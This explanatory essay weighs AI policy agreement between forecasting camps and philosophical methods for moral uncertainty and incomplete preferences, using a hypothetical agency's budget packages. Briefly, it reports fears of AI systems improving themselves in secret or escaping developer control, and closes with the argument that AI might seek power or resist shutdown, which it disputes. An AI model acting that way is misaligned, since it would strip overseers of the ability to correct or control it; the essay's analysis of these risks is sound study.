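*AI 2027* is a scenario by forecasters who expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and think that in 50 years humans will still do many jobs better than the best AI systems. A guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The two groups found it easier to agree on policy. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, both called for developers to disclose their safety measures and incidents, for independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, and for stronger protection of whistleblowers.

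Their reasons overlap only in part. The *AI 2027* forecasters fear that AI systems will automate AI research and then improve very quickly, perhaps in secret. Audits during training could reveal this early, and an employee might be the only person able to report it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would go so far, because they think AI needs slow feedback from the real world. But they agree that secret self-improvement would be dangerous, and that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning its behaviour may not fit people's values and expectations.

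People whose main concern is discrimination can support the same measures, since a whistleblower can expose a biased benefits system as well as an uncontrolled model. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) found that researchers who work on AI ethics and those who work on controlling advanced AI already support many of the same policies. Both groups also think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously.

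The joint statement by the *AI 2027* forecasters and the Princeton pair is little evidence of whether people with different values can agree, because the two groups mainly disagree about what AI will do. The agreement also leaves out some influential people who reject such rules altogether. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes "effective accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and a more nationalistic "tech right", which argues that regulation would help China overtake the United States.

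The agreement may also weaken once someone has to write the rules. "Incident reporting" could mean reporting every wrongful denial of a benefit, or only events like a model's escape from its developer's control. None of the 200,000 refusals in the example would count under California's definition of a catastrophic risk, so a law that used this definition could disappoint some of the people who campaigned for incident reporting. People who agree on audits may likewise disagree about what to test, because time spent testing a hiring program for bias is no longer available for testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon.

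Whistleblower protection avoids most of this difficulty, because it costs little and a single law can cover both kinds of disclosure. Agreeing on one of the four packages is harder, since each would use the whole $1 billion. The agency can use Sunstein's approach to identify policies that almost everyone would accept, but not to divide a fixed budget, unless people happen to favour the same package for different reasons.

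### Where agreement stops

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Narayanan and Kapoor responded in AI as Normal Technology that warnings of human extinction are sincere but mistaken and set back AI safety. But they agree that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They cite a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels on pandemics have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out.

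They even accept the expected-value calculations of *effective altruists*, who try to do the most good with limited resources, when the subject is pandemics. They reject extending this reasoning to the far future and to extinction caused by AI. They also object to treating AI's contribution to biological risk as an "AI safety" problem and trying to solve it by training models to behave better. In their view, AI amplifies dangers society already faces. If CATASTROPHE paid for vaccines and disease monitoring, they could support it for much the same reasons as Shulman and Thornley. They would have much less reason to support a version that paid for research on controlling superintelligence, even if both versions were expected to cut p by a tenth.

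Their objection is part of a longer dispute about how broad the AI safety movement should be. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argued for a broad one. She and a co-author had reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that very few explicitly concerned extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical safeguards. She expects an agenda based on ordinary engineering to attract more allies, because it leaves room for moral disagreement and doesn't require lawmakers to judge scenarios about superintelligence.

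Others have wanted to keep present harms and long-run risks apart. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, said that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly should have different names. Some people in the industry also feared that AI safety would become partisan if it included bias and content moderation.

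The dispute has since moved from definitions to political tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported in November 2025 that safety advocates had mostly worked inside companies and governments, but that some had begun organising protests and hunger strikes. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, a podcast from autumn 2026, two conservative campaigners describe bringing Republicans, parents and religious leaders into a coalition. The host, Liron Shapira, doubts that step-by-step legislation and protests against data centres will lead to limits on superintelligence quickly enough.

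A coalition needs more agreement than a single vote does. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use can sign the same petition as someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction. If the company then offers to recycle the water, it resolves the first person's concern but does nothing about the second's. To keep working together, they have to agree on what to demand next, and that depends on the reasons they set aside when they signed.

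AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, takes long-run risks seriously but starts from rights, democratic participation and evidence about harm to particular people. In its *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermists rely on expected-value calculations across countless future generations.

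The arithmetic supports part of this complaint. When the agency counted all future lives, CATASTROPHE came first at every p in the range, so no plausible number of refusals could have changed the decision. But people can support the same law without finding one another's reasons comparable. Loi and colleagues themselves suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against existential threats. A longtermist who agreed could join them in opposing such violations. Their complaint is stronger when applied to a budget, because a longtermist who accepts the calculation has no reason of her own to give up any of CATASTROPHE's money for PRESENT.

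### Adding up what rival theories recommend

An individual official may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*, and they call her confidence in each theory a *credence*. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes *maximising expected choiceworthiness* as the most influential proposal for such cases. Each theory gives every option a score for how choiceworthy it is. The official multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

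expected choiceworthiness = c₁ × W₁ + c₂ × W₂ + …

Here c₁ is her credence in one theory and W₁ is the score that theory gives the option. The method treats doubt about values the same way it treats doubt about facts.

Suppose p is 0.01%. The official has a credence of 95% in a theory that counts only people now alive and treats 1,000 refusals as equal to one death. She has a credence of 5% in a theory that also counts all future lives, with the earlier assumptions that one event in 100 would end humanity and prevent a trillion lives. Measured in deaths prevented, the scores are:

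| Package | Only people now alive | All future lives too | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRESENT | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| CATASTROPHE | 100 | 100,100 | 5,100 |
| MIXED | 400 | 70,400 | 3,900 |
| PLEDGE | 300 | 50,300 | 2,800 |

CATASTROPHE wins easily, although the official is 95% sure of a theory that ranks it last. It wins whenever her credence in the theory about future lives is above 1%. Critics call this *fanaticism*, because a theory she thinks is almost certainly wrong determines what she does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, because about 10^19 of them are alive. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat the example as decisive.

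The calculation also assumes that both theories use the same unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The second would get far too much weight because its numbers are a million times larger. In the table, both theories count deaths prevented, so a common unit seems natural. It is much less natural if one of the theories is about rights, since nobody knows how many prevented deaths are as choiceworthy as respecting a right.

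One remedy is to put each theory's scores on a scale from 0 to 100, as multi-criteria analysis does with each criterion. PRESENT then scores 100 on the theory about people now alive and 0 on the other, while MIXED scores 75 and about 70. With credences of 95% and 5%, PRESENT wins by 95 to about 75. To win, CATASTROPHE now needs a credence of about 72% in the other theory, up from just over 1%. The official's moral beliefs haven't changed, only the assumption about how to compare the two theories. An agency that used this method without stating that assumption would hide the most important number in its analysis.

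With equal ranges, as with fixed weights in multi-criteria analysis, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether to accept a theory that counts only humans or one that counts all sentient creatures. He receives three applications, for cash transfers to poor people, leaflets promoting veganism, and a programme against an infectious disease. If he has equal credence in the theories and gives them equal ranges, the disease programme wins. Then a fourth applicant proposes to inject rats with random chemicals. This is so bad on the theory that counts animals that the theory's range becomes seven times as wide, and the cash transfers win instead. He can avoid the problem by ignoring dominated options when he sets the ranges.

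The official could avoid comparing theories by following the one she has the highest credence in. But this ignores how much is at stake, and the result depends on how she counts theories. If she had a credence of 40% in a theory that favours CATASTROPHE and 30% in each of two slightly different theories that favour PRESENT, she would choose CATASTROPHE, but she would choose PRESENT if she treated the two similar theories as one.

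### Parliaments and bargains

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote. One delegation could follow his 2026 calculation about when to launch superintelligence, which counts only people now alive, and another could follow his earlier argument about future lives. He said the parliament seemed roughly right as a metaphor, but he left many of its rules open.

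Under simple majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates can decide everything. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose that 60 delegates care only about present harms and 40 care only about catastrophe. If each delegate votes for their favourite option, PRESENT has a 60% chance of winning and CATASTROPHE has a 40% chance, so the 60 delegates can expect 60% of what they want and the 40 can expect 40%. MIXED gives them about 66% and 70%, so both groups do better by agreeing to vote for it.

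Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the negotiation precise with a standard result from economics, the *Nash bargaining solution*. Each theory starts from a *disagreement point*, d, which is the score it would get if the talks failed. The best option is the one that maximises the product of the theories' gains, with each gain raised to the power of the credence in that theory:

(u₁ − d₁)^c₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^c₂

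Here u₁ and u₂ are the two theories' scores for an option. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a million doesn't change which option wins, so nobody has to compare units across theories.

Suppose that two delegations have equal influence, and that neither gets anything if the talks fail. With equal influence, the agency can simply multiply the two scores:

| Option | Score on present harms | Score on catastrophe | Product |
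|---|---|---|---|
| PRESENT | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CATASTROPHE | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| MIXED | about 66 | 70 | about 4,600 |
| PLEDGE | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Coin toss between PRESENT and CATASTROPHE | 50 on average | 50 on average | 2,500 |

MIXED wins by a wide margin. It still beats every other package, and every lottery between packages, as long as the delegation for present harms has between 30% and about 66% of the influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a nearly identical range in an example with a compromise that achieves 70% of each theory's goals.

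Outside that range, the solution is a lottery. If the agency can't use lotteries, MIXED wins even when one delegation has only 1% of the influence, because PRESENT and CATASTROPHE each leave one side with nothing and so have a product of zero. This would give a lot of power to a view that the agency thinks is almost certainly wrong.

The disagreement point can matter just as much. Suppose the agency already runs PRESENT and will continue to do so unless the delegations agree on something else. The delegation for present harms then has everything it wants and no reason to accept MIXED. In a negotiation between countries or companies, the disagreement point is what would happen if they walked away. There is no equivalent outcome when an official weighs moral theories, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities and find none uniquely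 compelling.

They also doubt that the method gives people what they like about compromise. In the table, a coin toss between PRESENT and CATASTROPHE is as good as PLEDGE, which is certain to make progress on both problems. Few people who want to support two causes would be equally happy to toss a coin and give everything to one of them. The weaker version of MIXED, which scored 45 on every criterion, does no better than it did under weighted sums. Its product is 2,025, so it loses to the coin toss.

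Results can also change with the number of decisions negotiated together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman with equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to the homeless or to reducing the risk of extinction. The choice about money matters most under utilitarianism, and the choice about killing matters most under common-sense morality. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each concedes the one that matters less to it, and each scores 9 out of a possible 10. If they bargain over the decisions separately, she tosses a coin for each, and their average score is zero. An agency can't negotiate all its future decisions at once, so it has to group them, and different groupings will favour different views.

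In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they say it is an open question which approach is better.

### Dividing the money

A simpler approach is to divide money among the views and spend each share according to that view. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) examines a form of bargaining in which each theory receives resources in proportion to one's credence in it. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor torn between a theory that favours global health and one that favours the long-term future. If her credence in the health theory is 60%, one plausible proposal is that she give 60% of her donations to health charities.

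Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has practised a version of this called *worldview diversification*. It sets aside money for several worldviews it finds plausible, such as one that gives most weight to people alive today and one that favours the far future, and looks for the best grants within each instead of comparing all grants on one scale. The far-future share can still be large in absolute terms. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

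Dividing a budget stops one theory from taking all of it, but can waste money. Suppose the agency gives $500 million to each delegation, and half the money buys half of what PRESENT or CATASTROPHE would achieve. Together the delegations prevent 100,000 refusals and 150 deaths and cut p by 5%. This is the same outcome as PLEDGE, which is worse than MIXED on every count. The delegations could do better by pooling their money to buy MIXED, but officials who run separate budgets may never notice the opportunity. A funder therefore needs a way for its programmes to pay jointly for projects that none of them would choose alone.

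The methods treat a small credence very differently. If p is 0.01%, and the official again has 95% and 5% credence in the two theories she was torn between, they recommend:

| Method | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, with a life counted equally in both theories | CATASTROPHE |
| Expected choiceworthiness, with equal ranges | PRESENT |
| Nash bargaining, with lotteries allowed | An 80% chance of PRESENT and a 20% chance of MIXED |
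| Divided budget | $950 million for present harms and $50 million for catastrophe |

The bargaining result assumes that, if talks fail, each theory's score is its lowest for any undominated package. People who disagree about values may also disagree about which of these methods is fair, and each side can work out in advance which one favors it.

### Who sets the shares

An individual can weigh moral views by how likely she finds them, but an official who spends public money needs more than her own 5% credence in a view to justify giving it 5% of the influence. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, contrast theories of how a person should act under moral uncertainty with *public reason liberalism*, which permits the state to act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people. A citizen who is certain that rights come first might reasonably ask why an official's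 doubts should decide how much rights count.

If the agency polled experts to set its shares, their opinions wouldn't be independent of one another. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, studied how effective altruism and longtermism shaped the field of AI safety through funding, recruitment and career advice. She found that more and more newcomers had no connection with these ideas but still had to pass through institutions shaped by them. Past donors would therefore have influenced the result of a poll of people in the field. A poll of AI ethics researchers would reflect the history of that field in the same way.

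Elections would give the shares more legitimacy, but they leave out most of the people at risk. The victims of the catastrophe could be anywhere, and future people can't vote in any country. If p is 1% and the risk is spread evenly across the world, CATASTROPHE prevents 10,000 expected deaths, of which only about 425 are American. A delegation that spoke only for American voters would have good reason to prefer MIXED.

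A parliament of theories can represent foreigners and future people better than a parliament of voters can, because it can include a theory that counts their interests. But the people who set each theory's share decide how much influence it gets. Foreigners and future people aren't there to object if that share is too small or to correct a delegate who misjudges their interests.

Whoever sets the shares should use the same ones for every option. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that if credences can shift freely with context, the result can contradict a ranking that all the theories have in common. For example, both theories in the earlier calculation rank MIXED above PLEDGE. But if the official judged PLEDGE by the theory that counts future lives and MIXED by the other theory, PLEDGE would score 50,300 and MIXED only 400, so she would choose PLEDGE.

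Supporters of a master metric may object that these procedures are also metrics, and expected choiceworthiness is one, since it converts every theory's verdict into the same unit. The Nash product also gives each option a single score. With equal shares, it treats a 1% increase in one delegation's gain as making up for roughly a 1% decrease in the other's. But this exchange rate is between two delegations' satisfaction, and people can accept it as fair without believing that any number of refusals is as bad as a death.

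But each delegation must still decide what it wants. The delegation for present harms cares about both refusals and deaths. It could give MIXED about 66 points without weighing one against the other, because MIXED does almost equally well on both. Suppose MIXED prevented only 50 of the 300 deaths, so that it scored 65 on refusals and about 17 on deaths. If the delegation cared mostly about refusals, the product would be close to 4,550 and MIXED would easily beat the coin toss. If it cared mostly about deaths, the product would be under 1,200 and MIXED would lose. The delegation's members would therefore have to agree on how many refusals are as bad as one death before they could bargain with anyone else.

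## Whether acting without a complete ranking is irrational

An official may be unable to say how many refusals are as bad as one death. She is sure that 10 would be too few and 10,000 too many, but any number from 50 to 1,000 seems reasonable. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 0.1%, so doubts about probability play no part. PRESENT then prevents 300 deaths and 200,000 refusals, while CATASTROPHE prevents 1,000 expected deaths. PRESENT is better if 50 refusals are as bad as one death, and CATASTROPHE is better if it takes 1,000, so she can't rank them. The standard theory of rational choice treats this as a fault in her preferences, but many pluralists think it is the right response to the values at stake.

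### What the axioms prove

The standard theory rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out its four axioms:

- *Completeness:* of any two lotteries, the person likes at least one as much as the other.
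- *Transitivity:* if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence:* if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when Z fills the remaining probability in both cases.
- *Continuity:* if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

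The theorem says that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if someone could assign a number u to every outcome so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u:

U(X) = q₁ × u(x₁) + q₂ × u(x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of X, and q₁, q₂ and so on are their probabilities.

Suppose an official prefers PRESENT to MIXED and MIXED to CATASTROPHE. An analyst can set PRESENT at 100 and CATASTROPHE at 0. If she likes MIXED exactly as much as an 80% chance of PRESENT and a 20% chance of CATASTROPHE, then MIXED gets 80. These numbers represent her preferences but not her reasons for them. She might care only about welfare, or she might weigh justice against lives, and the scale would be the same, so the theorem doesn't support value monism.

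Nor does it show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of them. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that defenders of completeness often say people make choices in the end. But an official who has to choose may just pick one of two packages, and her choice doesn't reveal whether she thought it better, thought the two equally good, or couldn't rank them.

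### A small improvement that settles nothing

If two options are equally good, a small improvement to one makes it the better option. Someone who doesn't mind which of two $10 pots she gets will choose whichever one gains a dollar. Suppose the agency finds a way for PRESENT to prevent 301 deaths instead of 300. If the official had thought PRESENT and CATASTROPHE exactly equal, she should now prefer PRESENT. But the improvement doesn't help her decide, so it seems she didn't think them equal.

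Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. The packages are equal only if one death is as bad as 285.7 refusals before the improvement, or 286.1 after it. The argument is persuasive because hardly anyone has views precise enough to tell these numbers apart. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives the example of a woman choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker. Neither life seems better to her, and another $1,000 in salary doesn't change that.

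A sceptic can reply that one package is better and the official just doesn't know which. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes this as a minority position. The position is hard to refute, but it is also hard to say what the official has failed to find out, since she already knows how many refusals and expected deaths each package prevents.

The philosopher Joseph Raz accepts the argument and concludes that the options are incomparable. John Broome thinks "better" is vague, so it is indeterminate whether PRESENT is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. One way to model this is to treat every rate from 50 to 1,000 as an acceptable way of making "better" precise. Each rate gives a complete ranking, but nothing determines which rate is correct. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) calls incompleteness and indeterminacy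 the two standard interpretations of examples like these.

Chang holds that the packages are comparable by a fourth relation, *parity*. Her argument starts with a package that is clearly worse than CATASTROPHE, such as one that prevents only ten refusals. The package then improves by ten refusals at a time, and later by one death at a time, until it becomes PRESENT. Chang thinks that such a small change in one respect can't make two comparable options incomparable. PRESENT must therefore be comparable with CATASTROPHE, and since it is not better, worse or equal, another relation must hold. The philosopher Luke Elson objects that this resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. If he is right, Chang's series of small steps is evidence of vagueness.

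The agency doesn't need to settle this dispute before it chooses. On all three views, a slight improvement or worsening can leave the official undecided, and monists think this makes her exploitable.

### Trading down

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves someone with less than she could have kept by not trading. Suppose the agency is running PRESENT, and ministers offer to replace it with CATASTROPHE. The official doesn't think CATASTROPHE is worse, so she may accept. A year later they offer to bring PRESENT back, but the cost of reorganising means it will prevent only 299 deaths. She doesn't think this is worse than CATASTROPHE either, so she may accept again. If she accepts both offers, the agency ends up with a slightly worse version of the package it started with.

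*There are no coherence theorems* credits this example to Chang and points out that nothing forces the official to make both trades. She could keep CATASTROPHE and lose nothing by her own lights. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book published in 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore constructs a series in which her preferences do seem to force a loss. She knows all four offers in advance, and if she accepts one, the series ends:

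| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PRESENT, preventing 299 deaths | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | PRESENT, preventing 298 deaths | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | CATASTROPHE | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | A slightly worse CATASTROPHE | She keeps PRESENT, preventing 300 deaths |

She reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 she could accept or decline. Declining offer 3 might therefore leave her with the worse CATASTROPHE, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to CATASTROPHE itself, so she should accept. Since she would accept offer 3, her choice at offer 2 is between PRESENT with 298 deaths prevented and CATASTROPHE, and she could choose either. Declining offer 1 might therefore leave her with 298 deaths prevented, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to 299 prevented. So she accepts 299, although she could have kept 300 by declining everything.

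The argument depends on the assumption that a rational choice depends only on the options that remain open. *There are no coherence theorems* rejects this and proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. At offer 4 she would then refuse the worse CATASTROPHE, because she has just declined the better one. At offer 2 she would refuse 298, because she has just declined 299. If she declines the first offer, she ends up with either the original PRESENT or CATASTROPHE, and neither is worse than 299. The post argues that this rule protects her from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and never makes her act against a preference, as long as her preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers.

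The drawback is that past choices now matter. Two agencies with the same values and options may have to choose differently because one of them rejected an option earlier. Gustafsson regards this as the mistake of caring about sunk costs. Once the original PRESENT is no longer available, he sees no reason for the official to care that she could have had it.

The official could also plan ahead. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule under which an agent compares whole plans instead of individual steps. The plan that ends with 299 deaths prevented is worse than the plan to decline everything, so the official rules it out at the start. Gustafsson had already argued against relying on plans, because someone who makes a plan may later have no reason to stick to it. Suppose the official planned to keep PRESENT but is considering the worse CATASTROPHE at offer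 4. She excluded that option because the better CATASTROPHE was available, but the better one is no longer available.

Another objection, from a commenter on Petersen's post, is that planning only narrows the agent's preferences at the start instead of later. An official who commits herself to PRESENT does behave from then on much like someone who preferred it all along. But she could have committed herself to CATASTROPHE instead, which a complete ranking with PRESENT on top would have ruled out.

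Gustafsson's objections are more convincing when applied to a private person than to a public agency. Citizens bear the loss from the whole series of decisions, and they can reasonably ask why the agency passed up an option that would have prevented 300 deaths and ended with one that prevents 299. Keeping a record of rejected options is also easier than agreeing on an exact number of refusals per death. It still takes some discipline, because a new minister may not feel bound by her predecessor's plan, and nobody can foresee every offer.

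### When a coin decides

Incomplete rankings raise a different problem when outcomes are uncertain. In "Take the Sugar" (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare illustrated it with a person who can't rank two items. A coin toss decides which item goes into which of two boxes, and someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes. Philosophers call this *opaque sweetening* because the person can't see which item comes with the dollar.

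In the agency's version, a coin toss has assigned PRESENT to one contractor and CATASTROPHE to the other. The agency must hire one of them without knowing the result. East will prevent one death more than its package normally would:

| Coin | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | PRESENT and one more death prevented | CATASTROPHE |
| Tails | CATASTROPHE and one more death prevented | PRESENT |

Each contractor offers a 50% chance of each package, and East adds a benefit in either case. East is therefore better by the principle of *stochastic dominance*, under which one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

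Yet the official knows that, whether the coin lands heads or tails, she won't think East's package better than West's once she sees the result, because one more death prevented doesn't settle the comparison. Under a rival principle, which Tarsney and colleagues call *statewise negative dominance*, a lottery isn't better than another if there is no possible state of the world in which its result is at least as good as the other's, so East isn't better.

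The two principles could not conflict here if the ranking were complete. East would be better after heads if PRESENT were at least as good as CATASTROPHE, and better after tails if CATASTROPHE were at least as good as PRESENT. Anyone who accepts gaps in the ranking therefore has to give up one of the principles. Hare and several others give up the statewise principle. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) agrees that stochastic dominance gives the right answer and credits the point to the philosopher Ralf Bader.

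This seems right for the agency, which can choose East without ranking PRESENT against CATASTROPHE. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) shows that if we drop completeness but keep the other axioms of a related theory, a person has a set of expected-utility scales instead of one. In the example, each acceptable number of refusals per death gives a scale. East prevents one more death on average whatever the number is, so it ranks higher on every scale. This applies Sen's approach to partial rankings to a gamble.

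Tarsney and colleagues try to show that incomparability has a higher price. Suppose that the artist's and the banker's lives are incomparable, and that a coin toss will decide how two people live:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | One artist, one banker | The same lives, swapped |
| Second | Two artists, each slightly better off | Two bankers |

In the first lottery, one person will become an artist and the other a banker, and each has a 50% chance of either life. In the second, each person has the same chances, but both will get the same life, and the artist's life is slightly better than in the first. The second lottery therefore gives both people better prospects and seems better overall. But if the two lives are incomparable, having two slightly better-off artists is not better than having one artist and one banker, and neither is having two bankers. It is hard to see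 how the second lottery could be better when none of its possible outcomes is better than any possible outcome of the first.

Giving up the statewise principle isn't enough for a believer in incomparability to answer this argument, because it uses a weaker principle, that a lottery can't be better if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other. Unlike the statewise principle, this one is consistent with stochastic dominance. Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in incomparability would do best to reject it anyway, especially if they understand gaps as vagueness. The set of scales supports that answer, since the second lottery is better on every scale. Rejecting the weaker principle is still a drawback, because it looked obvious.

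### Choosing among what is left

A gap in the ranking between two packages may not matter once the agency considers the others. At a p of 0.1%, MIXED is better than CATASTROPHE if fewer than 1,300 refusals are as bad as one death, which holds across the official's whole range. PLEDGE is dominated. PRESENT is better than MIXED only if fewer than about 117 refusals are as bad as one death. She can therefore reject CATASTROPHE and PLEDGE, but she still has to choose between PRESENT and MIXED. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) defends a rule for such choices and argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

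Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one of them by committing herself to it. The agency might commit itself to helping the people whom AI systems have already wronged, and choose PRESENT for that reason. This account fits an individual choosing a career better than it fits officials, who can't commit the public to a value merely by embracing it themselves. They would need authority to do so, for example from an election or a decision of the legislature.

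The agency could also draw lots. Wang thinks this is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. A lottery seems unfitting for the student described by the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. A lottery between PRESENT and MIXED would at least prevent officials from favouring their friends, but many citizens would expect a reason for the result. A vote may be more acceptable, and it works best after the agency has removed the worse packages, because with three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

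Finally, an official's role may give her a reason to choose. If the law created her agency to protect people who apply for jobs and benefits, she can choose PRESENT, while an agency responsible for national emergencies could choose MIXED. Neither agency has to claim that its package is better from everyone's point of view.

Monists object that this permits arbitrary choices, and the objection is strongest when several offices choose separately. Two offices could create the same kind of waste as the health and benefits regulators did in the earlier example, even if both used rates within the official's range. The loss is like the one in the money pump, except that it arises from choices made by two offices rather than in two different years. The offices could avoid it by planning together, but a common rate would be simpler if there were hundreds of offices.

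Pluralists answer that a complete ranking is falsely precise. An agency that equates 300 refusals with one death will choose MIXED, but so will an agency that uses any rate between about 117 and 1,300. Citizens learn more from that range than from the figure of 300, which suggests that someone has discovered the correct rate.

Gustafsson says that completeness requires only that a person be able to rank any two options when comparing them, not that they have ranked everything already, just as a calculator can add numbers it has never stored. But there is a correct sum for the calculator to find, while the two sides disagree about whether there is a correct number of refusals per death. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that, for many utility functions, no agent could feasibly compute the choices that satisfy the axioms, so agents would have to approximate them.

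Both approaches involve some arbitrariness, whether in choosing a rate that then applies to later decisions, as with a metric, or in choosing a package, as a pluralist does. A conventional rate therefore makes sense for offices that make many small decisions. An agency that makes one large decision every ten years has less to gain from such a rate, and it isn't irrational for the agency to do without one as long as it avoids dominated options and remembers what it has rejected.

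### Longtermism and AI

Some critics have used parity against longtermism. They argue that if ending poverty and slightly lowering the risk of extinction are on a par, a longtermist can't settle the choice by multiplying a small probability by trillions of lives. But although a small improvement to one of two options on a par doesn't make it the better option, an enormous improvement can. If one event in 100 ends humanity and prevents a trillion future lives, as assumed earlier, CATASTROPHE saves about a million expected future lives at a p of 0.1%. PRESENT could match that only if each wrongful refusal were about five times as bad as a death, and every rate in the official's range is far lower.

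Some philosophers make the stronger claim that the critics need. As Tarsney and colleagues report, Bader holds that two outcomes are incomparable if they differ only in whether some person exists, however good that person's life would be. On this view, a trillion additional lives would not make CATASTROPHE better. But this incomparability could spread widely, because almost any large policy affects who meets whom and therefore who is born. The agency might then be unable to rank even MIXED above PLEDGE.

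The philosopher Larry Temkin also challenges transitivity. In a simplified version of his argument, two billion people with very good lives seem better than one billion with slightly better lives. Three billion people with slightly worse lives seem better than the two billion. But after enough such steps, the largest population seems worse than the first, because its members' lives are so much worse. If all these judgements are correct, no scale can rank possible futures, and longtermists can't maximise the value of the future.

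This position has worse consequences than accepting gaps. Suppose a government prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and already has A. It can pay a little now to keep A, or wait. If it waits, it will be offered B, and if it declines, C. It would accept C, because it prefers C to A. Knowing this, it would accept B when offered, because it prefers B to C. So it pays now, because it prefers even A minus the payment to B, although it could have kept A for nothing by declining both offers. Each step follows from its preferences, and the rule about rejected options no longer helps because it assumes transitivity. Many people would rather give up one of Temkin's judgements about populations than accept such preferences.

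AI safety researchers have often used the argument about completeness to predict how machines will behave. They reasoned that advanced AI systems would avoid dominated strategies, would therefore maximise expected utility, and might then seek power or resist being shut down. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that no theorem shows that avoiding dominated strategies requires maximising expected utility, since a system with incomplete preferences can avoid them by remembering what it has turned down. This removes one reason to expect AI systems to seek power or resist shutdown, but leaves open what preferences the systems developers build will have.

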